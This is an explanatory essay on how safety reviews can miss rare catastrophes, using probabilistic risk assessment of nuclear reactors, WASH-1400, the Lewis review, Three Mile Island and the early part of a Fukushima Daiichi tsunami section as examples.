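# Who reviews the risk of rare catastrophes in complex technologies

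## How a rare catastrophe can drop out of a safety review

Safety review means examining how a technology could do harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. Nuclear power stations, airliners, offshore oil wells and, in the last few years, the most capable AI models all go through some form of it. The operator, the organisation that builds or runs the technology, does most of the reviewing. A regulator, a public body with legal power to set requirements and to permit or stop the activity, checks that work. Outside reviewers, who work for neither, sometimes advise. Much of the review covers failures that happen often enough to count, such as worn pumps, faulty sensors and minor injuries. An accident that could kill thousands is harder to review because hardly any operators have had one. Somebody has to imagine it, estimate its risk and decide what to do about it, and it can drop out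 of the review at any of those steps.

### Two risks with the same average

Routine operational risk is the risk of failures frequent enough to appear in an operator's own records, such as minor injuries, outages and defects. Tail risk is the risk of an outcome that is very unlikely and very harmful. The word "tail" comes from the thin far end of a probability curve, which represents the extreme outcomes.

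Suppose accidents at a haulage company kill ten people every year. A chemical plant kills nobody in an ordinary year, but each year it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a gas release that kills 100,000. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is ten deaths a year in both cases. An inspector who reviews the last ten years of records will find a hundred deaths at the haulage company, but there is a 99.9% chance (0.9999 to the tenth power) that she will find none at the plant. She can't infer much from the absence of deaths, because a plant ten times as dangerous would also have a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and a plant with a one-in-four chance of disaster every year would still have about a 1-in-18 chance.

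Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) note in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that specialists often express risk as probability times consequence. The product is easy to compare with a numerical target, but it is the same for the haulage company and the plant, even though a manager would need to handle the two risks quite differently.

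People do treat such cases differently. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2012) points out that smoking kills about 400,000 Americans a year but does not count as a catastrophe, because the deaths are isolated. A natural disaster with the same toll would count as a monumental one. The chemical plant's worst case has a fixed size, but the paper adds that real catastrophes tend to have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outliers occur far more often than under a bell curve and make up a substantial part of the expected loss. Before 2001, the worst terrorist attack in the United States had killed 168 people. The attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000. A planner who assumes that the worst past event is the worst possible one can therefore be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

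### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

When accidents are too few to count, engineers can try to estimate their risk from contributing events that they can count. The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list the sequences of events that lead to an accident and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. Siu and colleagues trace the framework to a 1967 proposal by the British safety engineer F. R. Farmer, who wanted analysts to consider a wide range of accidents instead of sorting them into "credible" and "incredible" ones. According to a University of Idaho course text, American reactor rules rested mainly on experience, test results and expert judgement before PRA spread. PRA has since been adopted beyond nuclear reactors. NASA (2016) uses it to assess the risk of losing a spacecraft's crew, and also describes its use for oil and gas leaks.

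A PRA is meant to answer what could go wrong, how often to expect it, and how much harm it would do. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to a study of the Fukushima accident, credits this definition of risk to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 wrote risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its outcome. The subscript *c* in their formula stands for "complete". Risk is defined as the full set of triplets, so an analyst who leaves some out has calculated only part of the risk.

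The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps of such an assessment for reactors. Analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and breaks down. Then they list initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each one happens. For each initiating event, they draw an event tree that forks at every safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure, until each path ends in safety or damage.

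To estimate the probabilities at a fork in the event tree, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backward from the failure of one system, such as "no water from the emergency pumps", to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it. They add the probabilities where any one of several faults is enough, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small, and multiply them where several independent faults must occur together. They then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path of the event tree, and add up the results for all the paths that end in damage.

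This answers the third question only as far as the reactor core. A Level 2 study also covers the radioactive material that escapes, and a Level 3 study covers the illness and economic loss that follow. The uncertainty grows at each level, according to the NRC, because steam, containment walls and wind direction are harder to model than pumps.

### Two diesel generators and a flood

A reactor goes on giving off heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity from somewhere. Take an invented power station that loses its outside supply once in a hundred years on average, or 0.01 times a year. Two diesel generators stand by, and either is enough to run the pumps. The fault tree for one diesel has three branches: it fails to start (probability 0.01), it starts but stops too soon (0.01), or it is away for repair (0.01). Any of these will do, so the diesel fails with probability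 0.03. If both diesels fail, the crew still has a few hours in which to get power back, and one time in ten it does not succeed. The path to core damage is then

0.01 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0000009,

or nine in ten million a year.

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 is right only if the two diesels fail independently, and often they don't. The same fitter may have made the same mistake on both, or both may run on the same bad fuel. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define it by a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which is whatever links the machines so that the cause reaches all of them.

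The beta-factor method accounts for this by assuming that a fixed share of each machine's failures come from causes that disable all the machines of its kind. If the share is 5%, the chance that both diesels fail from one cause is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, and the chance that they fail separately is 0.0285 × 0.0285, or about 0.0008. The total is about 0.0023, which raises the frequency of core damage to about 2.3 in a million a year. Adding a third diesel would cut the frequency by a factor of 33 if failures were independent, but only by about a third with the 5% share, because the shared causes would disable the new machine too.

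Real diesels are more reliable than the invented ones. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, works from US reactor data and uses failure probabilities of 0.1 to 0.3% for each failure mode, with roughly 0.3 to 1.6% of failures having a common cause. On these figures, two diesels both fail to start through separate faults about 5 times in a million demands, and through a common cause between 13 and 32 times in a million, depending on assumptions about test schedules. Shared causes account for a larger proportion of these double failures as each machine becomes more reliable. The same problem occurs outside engineering. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that before 2008 banks held very large numbers of mortgages but gained little protection from the numbers, since a fall in house prices could hit every one of them.

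The plant also faces a flood that comes once in 10,000 years. It disables both diesels, the switchgear and the grid connection, and the crew can't repair any of them in time. Every such flood ends in core damage, so there are no further probabilities to multiply.

| What the analyst counts | Core damage, per million years |
|---|---|
| Power cut, diesels fail independently | 0.9 |
| Power cut, 5% of diesel failures have a common cause | 2.3 |
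| The same, plus the flood | 102.3 |

Adding the flood raises the total more than fortyfold, and the flood makes up almost 98% of the new figure. The analyst got the diesels, the power cuts and the repair crew right, but left the flood off the list of initiating events. That omission could also reverse the review's verdict. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the NRC works with a subsidiary goal of core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, or 100 per million. The station meets that goal by a factor of 43 if the flood is left out, but narrowly misses it once the flood is included.

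Leaving out the flood would not matter if it added no more risk than the diesels do, but for that it would have to occur less often than once in about 430,000 years. No river or tide records go back that far, so an estimate that looks precise about machinery depends on an assumption about flood frequency that nobody can check by counting past floods.

### Unimagined, screened out, outside the rules

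Sometimes nobody has thought of the scenario. Siu and colleagues say that analysts can leave a scenario out because of the limits of knowledge at the time of the study, and this has happened several times in reactor PRA. Analysts developed detailed models of fire only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. They concentrated on reactors at full power until a French study in 1990 found that core damage could, under some conditions, be about as frequent at low power or during shutdown.

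Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2022), in *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis*, describe a smaller surprise at the South Texas Project. In December 1995 a reactor there shut down automatically after an electrical fault. Control rods drop into the core to stop the reaction, but three of the reactor's 57 stopped about six steps short of the bottom (a step is less than half an inch). The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design had become prone to buckling after some time in the reactor, a problem nobody had recognised in that type of plant. No harm followed, because the designers had left enough margin for the reactor to stay shut down with the rods a little high.

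Wortman and colleagues build a formal argument on this. An analyst can calculate the chance that a safeguard fails given what engineers know today. But the safeguard has to work when something dangerous happens, and that event may reveal a way of failing that nobody had listed. A probability computed from today's knowledge doesn't cover such a failure, and some failure modes are discovered only when they cause the catastrophe. They conclude that regulators should keep requiring safety margin and defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that no single failure is fatal), whatever the computed figure. An analyst could reasonably respond by adding an allowance for unlisted scenarios, but its size would be a matter of judgement, and no amount of data on components such as pumps would test it. The same is true of any allowance for model uncertainty, the chance that the analysis is wrong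 in its structure and not only in its input numbers.

Screening can exclude scenarios that somebody did think of, because analysts leave a scenario out of detailed analysis if they judge it too unlikely or too minor. A large plant has thousands of accident sequences, so they have to screen. In the usual safeguard, which Siu and colleagues describe, analysts start with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and focus on the scenarios that still look important, so that whatever they drop was small even under those assumptions. This works as long as the first estimate really was pessimistic. Suppose the analyst at the invented station has fifty years of river levels and guesses from them that the great flood comes once in two million years. She drops it, so nobody commissions the study that would have corrected her guess. Screening can also mislead when each decision is right. If analysts discard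 every scenario with a probability below one in a million a year, a hundred scenarios just under that threshold add up to nearly 1 in 10,000 a year.

A catastrophe can also drop out of a review because it lies outside the design basis, the set of accidents and natural hazards that a plant must by rule withstand. Engineers need a design basis because they can't build a flood wall without knowing how high to make it. But once the rule specifies a flood of a certain height, designers don't have to deal with a higher one, however likely it is. Rules can later be extended to cover what they left out. Designers of American reactors did not at first have to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, the accident in the diesel example. After PRA studies showed how much such a blackout contributed to the risk, the NRC adopted a rule in 1988 that every plant must keep its core cool through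 one for a set period.

Coverage remains uneven even where the method is well established. Siu and colleagues report that by 2016 the NRC had its own PRA model for every operating US power reactor. These models covered accidents that begin inside the plant while it runs at full power, but only a limited number covered fires, accidents during shutdown, or outside hazards such as floods. Many operators' studies around the world covered more.

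### Who has to look

The formal division of duties in nuclear safety is fairly clear. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes standards that many countries adopt in their own rules. The first principle in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives prime responsibility for safety to the person or organisation responsible for the hazardous activity, which in practice is the operator. According to training slides from Tokai University (2025), the operator cannot delegate this responsibility, which includes providing competent staff, training and procedures, checking design and quality, and controlling radioactive material and waste. The second principle requires governments to set up a regulator, which the IAEA's *GSG-12 Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* describes as founded in law, independent, fully funded and technically competent.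 The regulator sets requirements and checks whether operators meet them.

Outside reviewers can usually only advise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a standing expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1991 the committee told the agency that analysts should make a probabilistic risk assessment as realistic as they can and leave caution to the decision that follows. It warned that building pessimism into both risks self-deception or wasted money. Other industries divide the work in broadly similar ways, but their regulators differ greatly in how much they can demand and check.

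A rare scenario can go unexamined even when all these parties follow the rules. The operator may treat the regulator's requirements as the full list of what it has to consider, while the regulator may count on the operator's analysis to find anything the requirements missed. An outside reviewer reads whatever the two have produced. At the invented station, the operator meets the flood rule, the regulator confirms that it does, and nobody examines the risk of a larger flood. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that the United States has no single administrator over markets, courts and regulation, and that most agencies that help prevent catastrophes also have many other jobs. They say the convincing accounts of the 2008 financial crisis identify dozens of parties who behaved poorly or did not do their jobs.

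People also fail to act on some scenarios that they know about and have estimated. Viscusi and Zeckhauser attribute part of this to politics. A disaster is unlikely to happen during any one politician's term, so politicians tend to do little, even when prevention is well worth its price. Voters also could not tell if counter-terrorism measures had cut the chance of another attack on the scale of 2001 from 10% to 5% over a decade, though that would be a great achievement.

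Financial incentives can also lead a company to neglect a rare catastrophe. Viscusi and Zeckhauser value preventing one expected death at about $9 million, so preventing the chemical plant's ten expected deaths a year is worth $90 million a year. If the company that owns the plant is worth $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, and a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of losing it all costs the owners an average of $1 million a year. The owners therefore have a financial reason to spend only about a ninetieth of what prevention is worth to everyone else. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would still shift much of the responsibility for safety from regulators to the firms that create the risk, with one firm strictly liable for all the damage. They argue that a firm in charge can insist that its contractors work carefully. They concede that existing liability is limited to what a firm owns, which looks like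 the decisive problem for the largest accidents.

### The case for counting frequent failures

Operators and regulators who spend most of their time on ordinary failures have good reasons for it. The harm is certain, since the haulage company's ten deaths happen every year, and better brakes would prevent some of them next year. People also see the results of an improvement soon enough to learn from them. Finally, frequent failures can be measured. The NRC puts figures such as those in the Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* directly into its plant models, and counting has shown that some early expert guesses about how often accidents begin were too high.

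Even common-cause failures, which are much rarer, appear in the reports that plants file. An NRC study collected common-cause failures of emergency diesel generators from 1980 to 2000. The more recent data set that Degonish uses has six common-cause events and roughly 500 independent failures, which is enough for a rough estimate.

Small failures also sometimes come before large ones, so an agency can learn something about a rare accident from near misses, without waiting for the accident to happen. Congress requires the NRC to run a precursor programme, in which staff work out how close real events at American plants came to core damage. If the invented station lost its outside supply and at least one diesel did not work, the chance of core damage from that point would be about 1 in 250 by the figures above. Across a hundred such stations, an event of this kind would occur about once in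 17 years, while core damage along the same path would occur about once in 4,300 years.

All of this depends on the small failure and the catastrophe having a common cause. Diesel records contain no information about the height of a river. Viscusi and Zeckhauser remark that people in politics often don't pursue accomplishments they can't measure, and a maintenance department with a reliability target may be tempted to do the same. Suppose the invented station improves its diesels and halves their failure rate. The records would confirm the success within a few years, but the yearly chance of core damage, including damage from the flood, would have fallen only from about 102 in a million to about 101.

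## The first reactor risk study and the Three Mile Island accident

American regulators did not at first use probabilities to judge reactor safety. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Its design basis prescribed a short list of accidents, which applicants analysed using pessimistic assumptions. The most severe was a sudden break in one of the largest pipes carrying cooling water through the reactor. Engineers call any leak that drains the reactor a loss-of-coolant accident. Regulators generally assumed that emergency pumps able to cope with the largest break could also cope with a small one.

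*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), describes how the AEC tried to estimate the likelihood of a disaster. A 1957 report, WASH-740, estimated that a large pipe break could kill 3,400 people if emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year. A 1965 update for bigger reactors raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths. One attempt to calculate the probability of such an accident gave an upper limit of one major accident in 500 years of operation. Another gave a range from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand trillion. The AEC did not publish the update.

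In 1966 the AEC's advisers realised that molten fuel from the new, larger reactors might burn through the steel vessel and breach the containment. In response, the AEC demanded more redundant emergency cooling and shifted research from the behaviour of molten fuel to tests of the cooling systems. An industry association thought research into extreme accidents unnecessary, because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

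General Electric, which built reactors, objected that the prescribed accidents overlooked small mishaps that could turn into serious ones. The company was also arguing for looser containment rules, but its probability estimates did little to support its case. It estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff thought the shutdown system failed about once in every thousand times it was needed, and their adviser Stephen Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense".

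### Counting the ways to a meltdown

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. Wellock shows that several of the people in charge already wanted a particular answer. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". Commissioner James Ramey feared it would do the opposite and resisted any estimate of deaths. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had done hardly any of the analysis by then, offered a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health consequences.

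The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. The NRC had by then taken over regulation from the AEC. The study used 60 people, 70 person-years and about $4 million, and it combined the event trees and fault trees described in the previous section into one calculation for a whole reactor. Its analysts examined one plant of each main American type in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They then extended the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

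The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report put it at about 1 in 20,000. At the final rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a meltdown about once in 200 years. Rasmussen's guess of one in a million was for a somewhat different event, since most meltdowns in the study did little harm to the public, but Wellock says the new figure was high enough that "one in a million" no longer dominated regulators' thinking. The main causes were also a surprise. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, and little came from the prescribed accident or a burst reactor vessel.

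Few people outside the field read that far. Most readers saw the Executive Summary, which compared reactors with other dangers:

| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The summary added that other disasters, such as fires, dam failures and earthquakes, were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The charts behind this claim counted only deaths soon after the accident and, as a footnote explained, left out later cancers. The figures for cars and lightning came from recorded deaths, while the reactor figure came from a model of an event that had never happened in a commercial plant. The charts gave the reactor figure an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

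### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and told the NRC to use it more widely and more quickly. They said WASH-1400 gave the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. They also judged that its error bounds were "greatly understated" and that a factor of five was too small, but they offered no replacement.

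The reviewers objected, for example, to how the study calculated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core when a boiling-water reactor had to be shut down. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, three fail together once in a million. The analysts had no data to choose between these models, so they took the geometric mean, the square root of the product, and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They also calculated a failure rate from a single event, in which a shutdown system was out of order during a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany,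 and got a rate four to five times the study's estimate.

The study also sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. It applied results from two plants to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of those 98 lacked an automatic pump trip that, at Peach Bottom, cut the risk of one type of meltdown tenfold. Other errors overstated the risk. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and it often used the cautious assumptions customary in licensing. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. Lewis repeated this on American television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty.

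The reviewers were also unconvinced by the evidence for WASH-1400's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added a negligible amount to the risk. The study treated tsunamis and storm waves as negligible too, because coastal plants must be designed for the largest waves expected at their sites, but this assumes that the design basis is adequate.

The group was divided over the chance that the analysts had missed something altogether. Some members thought unidentified accident sequences could raise the total by a small multiple at most, because nobody had found one since 1975 that doubled it. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that such an analysis could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show. Experience could show very little, because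 the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, and there would be a 74% chance of such a record even if each reactor had a one in 1,000 chance of a meltdown per year.

Lewis and colleagues found that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave adequate priority to small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, even though WASH-1400 had identified them as important sources of risk.

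The NRC (1979) replied on 18 January, withdrawing its endorsement of the Executive Summary and saying it did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. It told staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received WASH-1400, and not to base any decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, and the commissioners supported wider use of PRA.

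Defenders of WASH-1400 thought the reviewers had gone too far. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the average core-melt estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports Lewis and colleagues' main complaint. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, conceded less. An EPRI study concluded that the bounds were perhaps understated but "not necessarily" greatly so, according to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*.

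### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. The light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

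The emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water. An instrument on the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, showed the water level rising, because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow. More than two hours passed before they closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and by then the core was uncovered. Engineers who got inside years later discovered that about half of the core had melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

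President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979 that the industry and the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and given too little attention to smaller failures. Automatic equipment has to deal with a large break because it develops within seconds, but a small leak takes minutes or hours, and the outcome depends on whether the operators understand what they see. The commission criticised the operators' training and procedures, but it traced the fundamental problems to the organisations around them, including the plant's owner, its manufacturer and the NRC.

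In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the leak in about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for operators. The people who understood the problem had no power to change the instructions, and clearer ones did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

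The NRC commissioned its own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. Rogovin's group likewise faulted the reliance on a few prescribed accidents, since several minor failures together could do more damage than one large failure that everybody had planned for. It recommended that the NRC rely much more on quantitative risk analysis.

WASH-1400 had correctly identified the kind of accident. It had ranked small leaks as a greater risk than large ones and treated human error as a leading cause. The Kemeny commission said that, on the study's figures, the United States should have expected an accident like this one in its 400 or so reactor-years of operation. But the study's total for core melts implies only about a 2% chance of one in that time, so the commission's claim is more plausible for a stuck valve and a small leak than for the destruction of half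 a core. Rasmussen's team had not analysed a Babcock & Wilcox plant, or predicted that a crew would misread its instruments and reduce the cooling water the reactor needed. The NRC could have learned from the study that operators needed training for small leaks, but not which mistake they would make.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better analysis and training would not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies are both complex and tightly coupled, which makes occasional disasters unavoidable. In a complex system, small faults in separate parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so a crew has no time to work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the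 system's structure, even though they may be rare.

On this view, the operators' actions at Three Mile Island were errors only in hindsight. They faced several faults at once and a misleading indicator light, and their actions made sense given what they believed was happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others, as the relief valve did. The remedies for complexity and tight coupling also conflict, because complex systems need operators who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need operators who immediately follow strict procedures. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

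Lewis and colleagues had considered a version of this worry in 1978. They thought that analysts could, in principle, add any combination of failures to an event tree once they had thought of it. The difficulty is thinking of it, and Perrow in effect claims that analysts will always miss some combinations. He is probably right, but this doesn't establish how much risk the missing combinations add, and a plant could have many of them and still be safer than the alternatives. Three Mile Island also fits his claim poorly. The same valve had stuck and operators had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier, so people did foresee this interaction, and clearer instructions might well have prevented the accident.

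### Safety goals and individual plants

After the accident the NRC used the findings of WASH-1400 in its rules, despite the flaws in the calculations. In 1986 it set out how safe a reactor ought to be. An average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year. The NRC also proposed a guideline, for its staff to examine, of less than one large release of radioactive material in a million reactor-years.

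The two health goals limit the risk to an average person living near a reactor. They do not become stricter when more people live nearby, and they do not directly limit how much land an accident could make uninhabitable. They therefore restrict the risk of rare catastrophes only indirectly, while the guideline on large releases does so more directly. Nobody can check such numbers by waiting for accidents, since 100 reactors would take 10,000 years to accumulate a million reactor-years.

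In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used a PRA to do so. The request at first covered events that begin inside the plant, and in 1991 the NRC extended it to earthquakes, fires and other outside hazards.

The agency meanwhile replaced WASH-1400 with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants completed in December 1990. Lewis and colleagues had found the peer review of WASH-1400 inadequate, and this time the NRC asked for an outside peer review of the draft. The new study also presented uncertainty more prominently. The NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that interprets the results, gives each core-damage frequency as a range whose top is ten to a hundred times its bottom. For Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the median was around one in a million a year, but the upper end exceeded one in 100,000. The report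 advises caution about any figure below one in 100,000, because at that level the accidents left out of the study may matter more than the ones in it.

Surry and Peach Bottom appear in both studies, so their estimates can be compared across fifteen years. The median estimates fell at both plants, but the ranges overlapped considerably, and the fall at Surry was small. Analysts had discovered that the seals on the main cooling pumps could fail and leak, a sequence that WASH-1400 had missed. Some of the Lewis group had feared that such an omission would turn up. This discovery raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold, but the plant's total still fell because the operator had connected the emergency water systems of its two reactors so that each could supply the other.

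Loss of all alternating-current power was now the largest contributor at both plants. Peach Bottom's two reactors could share four diesel generators, and a maintenance programme had cut diesel failures tenfold. PRA is most useful when it identifies which machines deserve operators' attention, as it did here. That advice would have been sound even if the estimated total had been wrong by a large factor.

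### Estimates against accidents

Assessments of WASH-1400's totals varied widely in the early 1980s. Science Applications, a firm that had earlier called the study too pessimistic, concluded in a 1982 report that the study's probabilities were too low. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the firm's new figures were about 30 times too high.

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, begin by comparing the core-damage frequencies estimated in PRAs with the number of accidents that had occurred. For typical Western water-cooled reactors, PRAs give frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, and lower for the newest plants. The world had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years by then, so even the higher frequency implies only one such accident or slightly more. There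 had been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima is counted separately.

Three accidents are not enough to refute the higher frequency, because if it were correct, three or more would occur by chance between 8% and 19% of the time. The lower frequency fits the record much less well as an average for the industry's history, since it would make the probability of three accidents at most about 1 in 2,000.

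The estimates look worse for large releases of radioactive material. PRAs typically put the frequency of large releases at a tenth of the core-damage frequency, so on the higher figures one would expect 0.1 to 0.15 of them. Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, caused large releases, and the chance of at least two is about 1% or less on those figures. Leaving out Chernobyl, where the Soviet-designed reactor had no Western-style containment building, leaves one accident, and the chance of at least one is between 10% and 14%. An estimate of how often nuclear power causes disasters has to count Chernobyl, but the accident is not a fair test of a model built for an American plant.

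Because such small numbers prove little, Sornette and colleagues also studied smaller accidents. They used a database of 99 events from 1952 to 2009, at many kinds of nuclear facility. The energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool compiled it by searching archives and press reports for nuclear incidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. They plotted how often losses exceeded each size and compared the result with a curve based on WASH-1400. The recorded losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, which means that a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. With any exponent below 1, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so the average of real losses keeps jumping as larger accidents occur. The WASH-1400 curve falls steeply above $1 billion and underestimates the frequency of larger losses by a factor of about 100.

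They explain the gap with a model in which an accident, at each step, either stops or continues with larger damage. To reproduce the PRA curve, an accident must have a 90% probability of continuing at each step, and each step must do 5% more damage than the one before. The recorded losses require 95% and 10%. Over fifty steps, these small differences make a runaway accident about 15 times as likely and the last step's damage about ten times as large. A small error could therefore produce a large gap, though the model does not identify which valves or decisions are responsible.

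The data limit how much this comparison can prove. The database mixes experimental reactors, fuel plants and power stations of several generations, while most PRAs describe one modern plant. Sornette and colleagues say the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. The record and the forecast may also count different costs. Sovacool counted lost production and damage to the plant, while the property damage in WASH-1400 consisted of moving people, decontaminating land and keeping contaminated food and water from the public. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, nearly all of it on the plant site, so Sovacool's record would include a large cost that the WASH-1400 forecast would almost entirely exclude.

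The age of the plants is a weaker objection. Sornette and colleagues divided the record into three periods, separated by the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The number of events fell from 3.6 a year between the two accidents to slightly above 2 after Chernobyl, but the proportion of large losses to small ones did not change detectably. Safety improvements seem to have prevented many incidents without making the remaining ones less likely to grow into large losses. But with 99 events split across three periods, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement.

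Many specialists would answer that PRA was never meant to forecast accidents. Sornette and colleagues accept that practitioners have long used it mainly to compare designs, find weak points and give operators and regulators a common basis for discussion. This defence is fair for the diesel generators at Peach Bottom, but it is harder to accept when a regulator compares a plant's total with a limit of 1 in 10,000, because the decision then depends on the absolute number. Even rankings depend on which accidents the analysis includes. Sornette and colleagues point out that PRAs usually treat one reactor at a time, in otherwise ideal surroundings, and so neglect an earthquake or tsunami that strikes a whole site and the region around it.

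## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 13 metres high reached Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on that coast. Three of its six reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had originally designed the plant for a tsunami of about three metres, but in 2008 its own engineers calculated that floodwater could reach 15.7 metres.

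### From three metres to six

TEPCO got its construction permits for Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972. Designers at the time usually estimated the largest likely tsunami from records of past ones, and TEPCO used the tsunami that crossed the Pacific after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) gives the resulting design height as 3.122 metres above the local reference sea level. All heights below use the same reference.

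In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional association, published a more systematic method. Engineers built a computer model of the fault behind each earthquake in the historical record, then varied the fault's features to find a "design tsunami" higher than any recorded or reconstructed. For Fukushima Daiichi the method gave 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some of its seawater pumps. When two prefectures published estimates of 4.7 to 5 metres in 2007, TEPCO did nothing more, because its figure was higher.

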